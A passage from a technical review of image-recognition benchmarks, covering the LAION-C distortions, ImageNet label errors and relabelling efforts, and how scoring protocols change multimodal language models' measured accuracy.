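The LAION-C researchers also argue that if models solve one dataset almost perfectly and fail on another, the second is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Strong models all had similarly high scores on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, while their LAION-C scores were lower and more varied. But the researchers chose the distortions partly because models did poorly on them, then adjusted their strength to make the top level nearly impossible, so the benchmark was designed to produce low scores. An image can also be hard because little information remains in it. The researchers estimate that shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object at the strongest level, which would be hard however many such pictures a model had trained on. Their argument also implies that one of the six distortions, the luminance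 checkerboards, is less likely to be out-of-distribution, because the best models scored over 97% on it.

Li and colleagues measured the differences between datasets with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which ImageNet-E also used. Using features from a CLIP ViT-B, they found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from LAION on the whole, at least as CLIP represents the images. But the distance compares only overall statistics, so it cannot show that LAION lacks similar pictures. If, hypothetically, one in every thousand images in LAION-400M were a photomosaic, a model could train on 400,000 of them and the statistics would hardly change. Renditions make up only about a tenth of LAION, yet they accounted for more than half of CLIP's accuracy on rendition sets. Part of the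 distance may also come from the subjects of the photographs rather than the distortions, since LAION-C covers only 16 kinds of object. Measuring the distance from LAION to the undistorted photographs would help separate the two effects.

A better check would use the 2023 method to find the LAION images nearest to each distorted image. Without that check, the evidence suggests that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but not that it is entirely new.

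### Whether the images can still be recognised

The team also checked that the distortions had not destroyed all the useful information. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-H, already trained on ImageNet's labels, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

| Accuracy | Before | After, all levels | After, strongest level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
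| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

Most of the images clearly contain enough information to identify the class. The exceptions are those with the strongest stickers, where the score of 14.3% is not far above guessing. The fine-tuned scores are better read as a minimum for the highest accuracy possible on these images. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for ordinary models, but OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned only on ordinary images, scored 98.6% on the checkerboards, slightly above that bound.

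They also don't prove that the object itself is recognisable. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned network relies on cues that people would not use. A strip of blue water between the stickers, for instance, makes a boat or a fish more likely than a chair.

The figures for shapes and stickers need checking. A breakdown by level in the same paper implies starting averages of about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers, instead of 64.4% and 24.6%. In the main results, BEiT-v2, another network in the study, scores 11.8% and 43.8%, close to the averages implied by the breakdown. The paper may mix results from different versions of these two distortions, so comparisons between models are less reliable on them than on the other four distortions.

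### People, vision models and multimodal language models

Nineteen university students took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Two practice rounds used undistorted images and distortions that did not appear in the real test. Each person then judged 600 images, which gave 11,400 answers. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion.

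GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 100 photographs from each class at every level of each distortion, 48,000 images in all. They received a short description of each class and instructions to answer with one class name, guessing if unsure.

| Accuracy | EVA-G | EVA02-L | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
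| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 28.0% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 49.8% | 18.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% | 20.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 23.4% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 21.2% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
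| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean | 67.5% | 66.8% | 57.8% | 19.9% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The best models matched the best people on vertical lines and glitches and came fairly close on mosaics. They were far ahead on the other three distortions. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, scored twice as high on shapes as the best person. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The two multimodal language models did better than the average person overall but worse on mosaics and glitches. When GPT-4o made mistakes on stickers, it typically named something shown in the patches. It also called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

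The comparison slightly favoured the best vision models. They had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and the test uses photographs from the same source, so their training covered similar surroundings. The students had no such training. EVA models are also trained to predict hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help them with shapes and stickers. If so, EVA's success is weaker evidence that it can cope with the unexpected, because missing pieces were already part of its training.

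Models and people often failed on different images. Their error consistency was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But each image had only one human answer, so the experiment did not measure how consistent two people's errors would be. On images this damaged, two people might also make quite different mistakes.

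### What a set can measure once the best models reach human level

LAION-C restores a large gap between foundation vision models' accuracy on ordinary images and on distorted ones. The CLIP ViT-H from the fine-tuning check scored 99.8% on ordinary ImageNet images sorted into the same 16 classes, but 57.3% on LAION-C. People also found the distorted images very hard, so a low score alone is not evidence of a weakness specific to machines. The mosaics and the strongest vertical lines are the most useful for finding such weaknesses, because people matched or outperformed the models on them.

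When the set came out, models still had room to improve on all six distortions, though only a little on the checkerboards. After fine-tuning, ViT-H averaged 87.7% across the six, 20 points above EVA-G. Further gains would be harder to interpret, because a model that exceeds human accuracy on heavily covered pictures may just be guessing better from the background.

LAION-C can still rank models. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27 points among nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, compared with about 10 on other sets. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between distortion levels, because the average scores of the four such models in their main results have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. Across 40 models, roughly 83% of pairs ranked in the same order on LAION-C as on ImageNet-C.

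A ViT-B/32 pretrained on the web dataset LAION-2B scored 36.4%, while a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large labelled collection, scored 47.1%, although their ordinary ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. The two highest-scoring models, both EVA models, were pretrained on only 30 to 38 million images, far fewer than LAION-2B contains. These results suggest that adding web images is not enough to handle distortions that the web rarely contains. However, the models also differ in size, patch size and input resolution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

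It is uncertain whether any of these results carry over to natural images. Cameras do not produce photomosaics, and Li and colleagues present the distortions as a stand-in for unexpected inputs rather than as examples of what a deployed system will receive. Some of the skills the distortions test are useful elsewhere. Recognising a dog made of unrelated tiles requires attention to the overall shape, and earlier experiments with unusual poses found that people use overall shape where networks often do not.

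In earlier results, augmentation that helped on ImageNet-C did not help with ImageNet-D's unusual settings, and one vision transformer ranked much lower with pasted occluders than with real ones. A high score on images with stickers pasted over them may therefore be weak evidence that a model can recognise a dog behind a fence.

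## How much of the remaining error is in the labels, 2020 to 2026

LAION-C takes its photographs and labels from ImageNet's validation set, and some of those labels are wrong. A model can therefore recognise a distorted object correctly and still be marked wrong. The other hard sets also contain wrong labels, so part of the measured error on every set comes from the labels.

ImageNet's builders collected pictures by searching for a class name, then asked crowd workers whether the name fitted, but not what else was in the picture. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the search query usually decided the label, and the label often does not match the most prominent object.

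### Four kinds of label fault

Some labels are wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. Other mistakes are much harder to notice. An ImageNet photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, and a non-expert would find the two species almost identical. Volkov's team confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

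Many pictures show several valid objects but have only one label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) includes a picture of an ox, a barn and a fence, which are all ImageNet classes, but its only label is "ox". A model that answers "barn" is marked wrong even though the picture shows a barn.

Some class definitions overlap. A tusker is any animal with tusks, which includes African elephants, yet "tusker" and "African elephant" are separate classes. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are also separate classes. A class's name may also not match its pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet*, a 2024 paper from the same Prague group as Volkov, found that "tiger cat" contains striped domestic cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

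Finally, a picture may show nothing from the 1,000 classes. ImageNet has a class for reflex cameras but none for compact cameras, so a picture that shows only a compact camera has no correct label.

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, all with different labels there, so a model that perfectly remembered its training images would be marked wrong on all 797. Among the copies they could check, about two thirds of the training labels were also acceptable, which suggests that the choice of a single label can be arbitrary.

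### Why hard sets collect bad labels

Keeping only the images that a model fails on can raise the share of bad labels, even if no one makes a new labelling mistake. Suppose a pool has 10,000 images and 200 of them (2%) have bad labels. A good model is marked wrong on all 200 because it gives the true answer, and it also fails on 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. If researchers keep only these 690 images, 29% of them have bad labels.

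A better model makes this worse. If it failed on only 1% of the well-labelled images, the selected set would contain 200 bad labels and 98 real mistakes, so two thirds of it would be mislabelled. Using several surrogate models does not solve the problem, because good models tend to agree on the true answer and will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled image.

The assumption that the model fails on every bad label is too strong, especially for models trained on ImageNet, which have learned some of its labelling patterns. If the model reproduced half of the wrong labels in the first example, 100 of its 590 failures (17%) would have bad labels, still more than eight times the share in the pool. For this reason, people checked the selected images for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D.

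### Reviewing the models' mistakes, 2020 to 2024

The first relabelling of the whole validation set was ReaL, short for "reassessed labels", which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues introduced in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). To propose labels, they chose six of 19 models, which together found more than 97% of the correct labels in a small sample reviewed by experts. Crowd workers then judged the images on which the six disagreed. Under ReaL scoring, an answer is correct if it matches any accepted label.

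Beyer and colleagues estimated that ReaL removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They also scored ImageNet's original labels as if a model had produced them, and found that recent models had begun to score higher. They concluded that the original labels might be nearing the end of their usefulness.

Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues examined every remaining mistake of ViT-3B, a very strong vision transformer with three billion parameters. They used about 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had collected multiple labels in 2020. ViT-3B appeared to make 676 mistakes on them. Five of the researchers reviewed these and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found through an image search that taxis there were the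 same model of car with the same style of number plate, so they accepted the answer.

The panel decided that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the answer was acceptable or debatable, or the label was faulty. It rated about 41% of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. One major mistake was calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were minor, such as confusing two similar breeds of large white dog.

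The result was similar on other images and with another model. In a sample of 100 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels. A second model, Greedy Soups, gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, and the panel found that 92 of them were also correct or had problematic labels.

This kind of review can only raise a model's score, because the panel looked only at images where the model's prediction differed from the label. The panel could not catch predictions that matched a wrong label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and later relabelling showed that it matters a good deal.

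Expert review is also slow, so Peychev and colleagues automated it and sorted the errors of 962 models. Their program first removes errors caused by overlapping classes or missing labels. It then looks for confusions between similar classes, using 161 hand-made groups, and for objects that have no ImageNet class but resemble one that does. Next it sets aside errors on examples that Vasudevan's panel had identified as atypical, and errors where the model names something that often appears with the labelled object, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask. It classifies the remaining errors as severe failures.

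Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, and for the best models the program explained up to 95% in total. That 95% includes real mistakes with a clear cause, such as naming skis that are not in the picture, so not all of it is label noise. The program also picks the mildest explanation that fits. Of ViT-3B's 378 remaining mistakes, it left 62 unexplained, while the human panel had rated about 155 as major.

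### Relabelling every image, 2026

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026) reports results on new labels called ReGT. These cover 31,250 validation images in 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife that only an expert could identify. Trained annotators labelled every object belonging to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whether or not a model had got the image wrong. They found several valid labels for 37.9% of the images and none for 4.3%. By the team's figures, a further 9.6% had at least one valid label, but not the original one.

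The next table gives accuracy on the original labels, on ReGT, and on two groups of images with exactly one valid label. The original label was right in the first group, and the annotators replaced it in the second.

| Top-1 accuracy | Original labels | ReGT | One label, original kept | One label, original replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 96.37% | 26.82% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.17% | 88.91% | 95.05% | 27.24% |
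| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.14% | 87.12% | 92.55% | 33.90% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 86.12% | 38.28% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 76.68% | 77.79% | 37.91% |

GPT-4o gains six points, while EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, stays at 90%. The gap shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on ImageNet's labels in training benefit more from better labels.

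The team counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 images with no valid label, which inflates every model's score. Leaving those images out lowers GPT-4o's ReGT score to 81.6% and EVA-02's to 89.6%. The gap between them is then 8.0 points, so the scoring rule explains little of the change.

EVA-02 scores about the same under the original and new labels, but it is not correct on all the same images. Kisel and colleagues also report the share of images on which each model is correct under both sets of labels. For EVA-02 this is 84.4%, so it lost credit on about 1,800 images and gained it on about 1,770. On every image where it lost credit, EVA-02 had predicted an original label that the annotators rejected. The annotators rejected the original label but found at least one valid label on 2,972 images, and EVA-02 predicted the rejected label on about 61% of them. GPT-4o did so on about 38%.

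The new ReGT labels are sometimes wrong too. In a second pass, annotators reviewed the images where ReGT contradicted the original label. They saw the original label, the ReGT label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order, without being told which was which. On roughly 1,500 of these images, GPT-4o had named a valid class that differed from ReGT. In about half of those cases, the annotators either adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the disputed images rose from 34% to 55% when measured against the revised labels.

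That is a high rate of revision for labels made by trained people, although it applies to the most difficult images. Some of the revisions may be due to suggestion, since people are more likely to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one. The first pass has a similar weakness, because the annotation tool showed 20 model predictions for each image. Labels made with help from web-trained models may agree with such models slightly too often, which could account for part of those models' gains.

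### The complete relabelling, and how scores depend on the labels

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues extended the work to all 50,000 validation images and called the result ReImageNet. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of all the images, 8.3% needed a different label and 3.8% had no valid label. A 2021 estimate, based on images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, was 5.8%.

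In ReImageNet, 33.3% of the images have several labels, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier efforts. Volkov and colleagues attribute the higher figure to their first rule, which asked annotators to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team later changed the rule to ask only for objects that stand out at first glance.

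Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on several label sets, including ReaL, the labels from Shankar and colleagues, and a 2020 set from Tsipras and colleagues. Their counts also make it possible to repeat Beyer's exercise of scoring ImageNet's original labels as if they were a model's answers. Each row leaves out images with no valid label in that row's label set.

| Label set | Images covered | Original labels, as answers | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
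|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 46,837 | 90.3% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 77.6% |

EVA-02's accuracy varies by almost 12 points depending on which labels are used, though it scores about 91% on the original ImageNet labels in all of these samples. In every row, its accuracy is within 1.4 points of the original labels' own score, and it scores higher on label sets that accept more of the original labels. GPT-5.4's accuracy varies by only about four points. At this level, a difference of a point or two between ImageNet-trained models is weak evidence that one recognises objects better than the other.

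### Label ceilings

ReImageNet's annotators accepted the original ImageNet label for 43,964 of the 50,000 images, so a model that recognised every object correctly could score at most 87.9% on the original labels. To reach that score, it would also have to guess which object the label refers to whenever an image shows several. If it chose among the valid labels at random, it would score about 69%.

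EVA-02 scores 90.7% on the original labels, above the ceiling for a perfect recogniser, most likely because it has learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its classes. On the 1,886 images where annotators found no valid class, EVA-02 gives the original label about three quarters of the time. GPT-5.4 does so about 40% of the time, which suggests that many of these labels are nearly right, or that the annotators were sometimes too strict, in which case the ceiling would be somewhat higher.

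Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are bad, which implies an accuracy ceiling of 85.3%. This assumes the estimate describes the finished set of 10,980 images. If it described an earlier stage of cleaning, the ceiling would be higher. It also assumes that a perfect recogniser would be marked wrong on every image with a bad label, and that the labels of all the other images are complete. The true ceiling is higher if some of the bad labels are only incomplete, and lower if some of the other images contain valid objects that nobody listed.

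Label noise explains some of ImageNet-Hard's difficulty at launch, but not most of it. EfficientNet-L2 scored 39.0%, 46 points below the 85.3% ceiling set by bad labels. Those labels could explain at most 14.7 of the 61 points it lost, or about a quarter. Even if twice as many labels were bad, the ceiling would be 70.6%, still far above the model's score.

Volkov and colleagues estimated label error indirectly for six other sets. They looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet, they used the new labels to measure how often that shared answer was wrong. On each harder set, they measured how often it contradicted the set's label. If the models are wrong together equally often on both, the difference between the two rates is the share of bad labels among the harder set's images on which the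 models agree.

For ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 of the 7,500 images. Their shared answer contradicted the label on 14.8% of these, compared with an error rate of 2.57% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The 12.23-point difference corresponds to 433 of the 3,541 images having bad labels, or 5.8% of the whole set. The last column of the table subtracts each such share from 100%.

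| Test set | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer contradicts the set's label | Estimated bad labels | Share of the set | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| CounterAnimal | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
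| ImageNet-R | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

These numbers are lower bounds, as Volkov and colleagues call them, only if the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on a hard set than on ImageNet. That is doubtful. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fooled two classifiers, and a picture that looks like something else may well fool GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 in the same way. If their shared error rate on ImageNet-A were 10% instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 bad labels to 170. But the method also ignores every image on which the two models disagree, which is more than half of ImageNet-A, and some of those must have bad labels too. The figures are best treated as rough estimates that could be too high or too low, and improving them would require someone to look at the images.

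Peychev and colleagues partly checked ImageNet-A. Overlapping classes cause less than 0.8% of models' errors there, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet, so choosing 200 clearly different classes worked. But they skipped the search for missing labels, because each picture in ImageNet-A was meant to show a single object. Since Taesiri and colleagues found ImageNet-A's photographs more crowded than ImageNet's, the search might have found some missing labels.

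Volkov's estimates do not cover ImageNet-D. The 91% agreement among its crowd workers does not give a ceiling either, because they answered lenient questions that could let wrong labels through.

### Noise or real mistakes

The evidence that the remaining error is mostly noise is strongest for ImageNet-trained models on ordinary ImageNet. Judged by the original labels, ViT-3B gets 10.5% of images wrong, which would be about 2,100 of the 20,000 images that Vasudevan's panel worked with. Only about 155 of its answers were major mistakes, or roughly one for every fourteen errors. Similarly, the accuracies and image counts that Volkov and colleagues report imply that EVA-02 makes about 4,150 errors on ReImageNet, two thirds of them on the small group of images whose original label the annotators rejected. Many of those errors probably come from what the model learned from ImageNet's labels, not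 from an inability to recognize what is in the picture.

Kisel and colleagues extend the argument to multimodal language models, attributing much of the models' reported weakness to noisy labels and flawed scoring. Better labels do raise these models' scores the most. But GPT-5.4 makes about 10,760 errors on ReImageNet, and 78% of them are on images where the original label is still valid. On the simplest images, with one valid label that both old and new annotators accepted, it gets 19% wrong, compared with 3% for EVA-02. Bad labels cannot explain these errors, although the way researchers convert the model's free text into a class name might explain some of them.

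Vasudevan and colleagues also showed that serious mistakes remain after careful review, and that different models make the same ones. Their ImageNet-M set contains 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake, and they tried to list every acceptable label for each image. Because the images were chosen for these failures, the four models' low scores on the set mean little. A version of CoCa fine-tuned on ImageNet, which was not used in the selection, scored 91.0% on ordinary ImageNet but got only 42 of the 68 right. The set is too small to rank models, but a perfect score on it should be possible, unlike on ImageNet as a whole.

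Accepting any of several labels can also hide mistakes, because a model needs to recognise only the easiest object in the picture. Volkov and colleagues removed this advantage by cropping 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops, and the largest SigLIP 2 model's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%. A drop was to be expected, since some of the objects are small and have lost useful context, but both models still get more than a fifth of the objects wrong.

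The evidence of real model mistakes is clearer on the hard sets. Peychev's program could explain at most half of the best models' errors on ImageNet-A, a far smaller share than on ImageNet, even though it always picks the mildest explanation. For a model that scores 60% on ImageNet-A, the estimated bad labels would account for about six of the 40 points of error. For a model that scores 92%, they could account for most of the remaining eight points.

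## Putting fixed-label image sets to multimodal language models, 2023 to 2026

An ImageNet classifier can only output one of its 1,000 classes. A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, receives a picture with a written question and replies in free text, so researchers have to decide which class, if any, the reply matches. How they match replies to classes can change a model's score more than correcting the labels does.

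Free-text answers are hard to match to a fixed list of labels for two reasons. First, the model may name something other than the labelled object. Liu, Xiao and colleagues report in *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) that LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024, tends to name common categories, such as "person" for a photograph labelled "bikini". Second, the model's answer may not be on the list. In their March 2026 study, the most thorough comparison of scoring methods so far, Kisel and colleagues include a photograph labelled "lens cap" for which Qwen3-VL, released in 2025, answered "camera lens", which is not an ImageNet class.

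### Scoring one photograph in different ways

Suppose a researcher tests a model on the lens cap photograph.

In a multiple-choice test, the question lists a few class names, one of them correct, and the model replies with a letter. The difficulty depends on the wrong options. If they are, say, teapot, lynx and lighthouse, the model can find "lens cap" by elimination. Liu and colleagues also tried wrong options whose names are closest in meaning to the label according to BERT, an older language model. For "lens cap" this gives swimming cap, bottle cap and shower cap, which have similar names but look quite different. Kisel and colleagues preferred classes that EVA-02, the ImageNet-trained transformer, often confuses with the correct one.

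A closed-world protocol lists all 1,000 class names in the prompt and requires the model to return exactly one. The answer "camera lens" counts as wrong because it is not on the list.

In an open-world protocol, the model receives no list. Kisel and colleagues asked for the most specific label for the dominant object and gave examples such as "ceramic coffee mug with floral pattern". There are two common ways to score the reply:

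- Text matching accepts a reply that contains the label. "Camera lens" fails, but "a camera lens with its lens cap on" would pass.
- Embedding matching uses a text encoder to embed the reply and every class name, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the reply's. "Camera lens" might end up as "lens cap", which is correct, or as "reflex camera", which is wrong. The encoder never receives the picture.

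Kisel and colleagues also combined the last two protocols into one they call CW+. The model gets the full list of classes, and embedding matching assigns any answer not on the list to the nearest class.

A slower method avoids stray answers altogether. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, a different group from the makers of ImageNet-D, calculated how probable the model finds each class name as a reply and took the most probable one. They also ranked the names by

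t × p(name | picture and question) + (1 − t) × p(name | question alone).

When t is above 1, the second term is negative, which penalises names that have a high probability under the model even without the picture. For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, ImageNet accuracy was 22.8% with text matching, 35.3% with average word probabilities and 47.6% with this penalty. With 1,000 classes, the method takes about 1,000 times as long as generating one answer.

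### How far the protocol moves the score

Kisel and colleagues gave four models the same 625 photographs, each from a different class. The first three columns show scores when the models chose from four options. All scores use ImageNet's original labels.

| Model and release year | Random wrong options | Similar names (BERT) | Classes EVA-02 confuses | All 1,000 classes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
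| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 99.28% | 88.59% | 79.93% | 42.56% |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | 99.64% | 92.68% | 83.72% | 63.68% |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 99.34% | 93.13% | 85.80% | 64.16% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.62% | 95.86% | 90.66% | 74.69% |

All four models score within 0.4 points of one another with random wrong options, but they are 32 points apart with the full list. Guessing explains little of the difference between the two formats. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, removing the lucky guesses lowers GPT-4o's score with random options from 90.66% to 87.5%, still 13 points above its score with the full list. Most of the difference comes from the plausible classes that a short list leaves out.

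Random options also hide bad labels. Annotators had rejected the original label on 55 of these photographs and found no valid class for another 33. GPT-4o still chose the original label on nearly all 88, presumably because the other three options fit the picture even less. About one in seven of its answers scored as correct therefore named something that, according to the annotators, was not in the picture.

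Kisel and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.19 points for GPT-4o's score of 74.69%, but this reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 625 photographs. The sample is small enough that a different 625 photographs could easily change the score by three points.

Their larger test used 31,250 photographs from the same 625 classes, with all 1,000 names in the closed-world prompt.

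| Model | Closed-world | Closed-world, strays mapped | Open-world, embedding matching | Stray answers in closed-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 66.74% | 68.74% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 76.40% | 70.92% | 5.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision's score differs by almost 19 points between protocols, and the models' ranking changes too. InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points in the closed-world protocol but loses to it by three in the open-world protocol. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. Comparisons of how well these models recognise objects therefore need to include the protocol.

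Mapping stray answers to classes helps LLaVA-OneVision most because that model gives so many of them. The study reports that 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's stray answers and 34% of GPT-4o's were mapped to a correct class, judged by the new ReGT labels. These shares include answers for photographs with no valid label, where any answer counted as correct. Without those photographs, the shares are 40% and 23%.

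Qwen3-VL's open-world score also depended on the text encoder, ranging from 57.65% to 68.74% across encoders and across two ways of embedding each class name, either alone or averaged over several sentences. The researchers chose the best encoder for each model using the same photographs they scored it on, so the open-world and mapped scores are probably slightly too high.

### Why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions

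Zhang and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, concluded in May 2024 that multimodal language models are much worse classifiers than CLIP. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the label. On ImageNet, GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5% without a list of possible labels and 60.6% with one, compared with 74.8% for the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14.

Some of the low scores come from text matching. On Stanford Cars, where each label gives the make, model and year, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1% without a list of the labels and 58.2% with one. It probably recognised many of the cars without the list but rarely used the exact wording of the label. A list did not help every model. Claude 3 Opus scored 53.6% on ImageNet without one and 51.1% with one.

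Seven months later, Liu and colleagues reported that recent multimodal language models had caught up with CLIP. They used multiple-choice questions with 26 options, with the wrong answers chosen at random, and gave CLIP-type models the same options. Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, scored 97.4% on ImageNet, compared with 96.3% for OpenAI's CLIP and 97.7% for SigLIP. On ObjectNet, LLaVA-OneVision scored 88.0% and SigLIP 85.7%.

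Both studies tested the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet. It scored 22.8% with free text and 76.3% with 26 options, but was far behind CLIP in both studies. Their conclusions differ partly because Liu and colleagues tested models newer than LLaVA-1.5.

The options also made it easier for those newer models to look equal to CLIP. CLIP scores about 75% when choosing among all 1,000 classes and 96% when choosing among 26, so the shorter list removes most of the distinctions it gets wrong. In the 2026 study, Qwen3-VL's best score was 14 points below SigLIP's 82.4%, although Qwen3-VL is newer and much larger than Qwen2-VL. Liu and colleagues also found a gap on a set of 200 bird species, where all the wrong options are birds too. Qwen2-VL scored 79.5% and SigLIP scored 93.7%.

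A short list of classes can make the accuracy gap between two models look small even when their error rates are very different. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of classes from 100 to two, LLaVA-1.5's gap to CLIP fell from 46 points to 6. But the ratio of LLaVA-1.5's error rate to CLIP's rose from 7.3 to 23.9, because CLIP made almost no mistakes with two classes.

The difficulty of the wrong options alone does not explain why the two studies disagree. When Liu and colleagues replaced the random names with the 25 closest to the correct one according to BERT, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell only 2.3 points, to 95.1%. Qwen3-VL scored lower in the later study, at 93.1%, although it faced just three BERT-chosen wrong options, which should have been easier. The studies used different photographs, prompts and class names, any of which may explain the lower score.

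A third study, by Conti and colleagues (2025), used open-world questions. According to Kisel and colleagues, it found that embedding matching was the most effective way to interpret the replies. They also cite it as suggesting that multimodal models perform about as well as CLIP-type ones, but say that it covered only multimodal models and did not report ImageNet results. It is therefore better evidence about how to score free text than about whether multimodal models have caught up with CLIP.

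Zhang and colleagues had already reported closed-world ImageNet scores for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Vision, although Kisel and colleagues describe themselves as the first to use ImageNet's full class list. Kisel and colleagues' new contribution is to compare protocols on the same models and photographs.

A low score under any of these protocols may also understate what a model has extracted from the picture. LLaVA-1.5's written answers on ImageNet were usually wrong, but when Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal features, it reached 77.1%. Training LLaVA-1.5 to write ImageNet labels raised the accuracy of its written answers to 85.7%. The researchers concluded that the model mainly lacked training data linking these pictures to their class names.

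### ImageNet-D with two options

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D and used it to test multimodal models. They asked each model to name the main object in an image, choosing between the correct class and the wrong class in which CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most confidence. Random guessing should score about 50%.

If a model knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its expected accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2. Solving for k corrects for guessing and gives k = 2a − 1. Under this assumption, a model with 75% accuracy knows half of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly.

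| Model and release year | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | ImageNet, corrected | ImageNet-D, corrected | Drop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | 79.32% | 49.65% | 29.7 points | 58.6% | −0.7% | 59.3 points |
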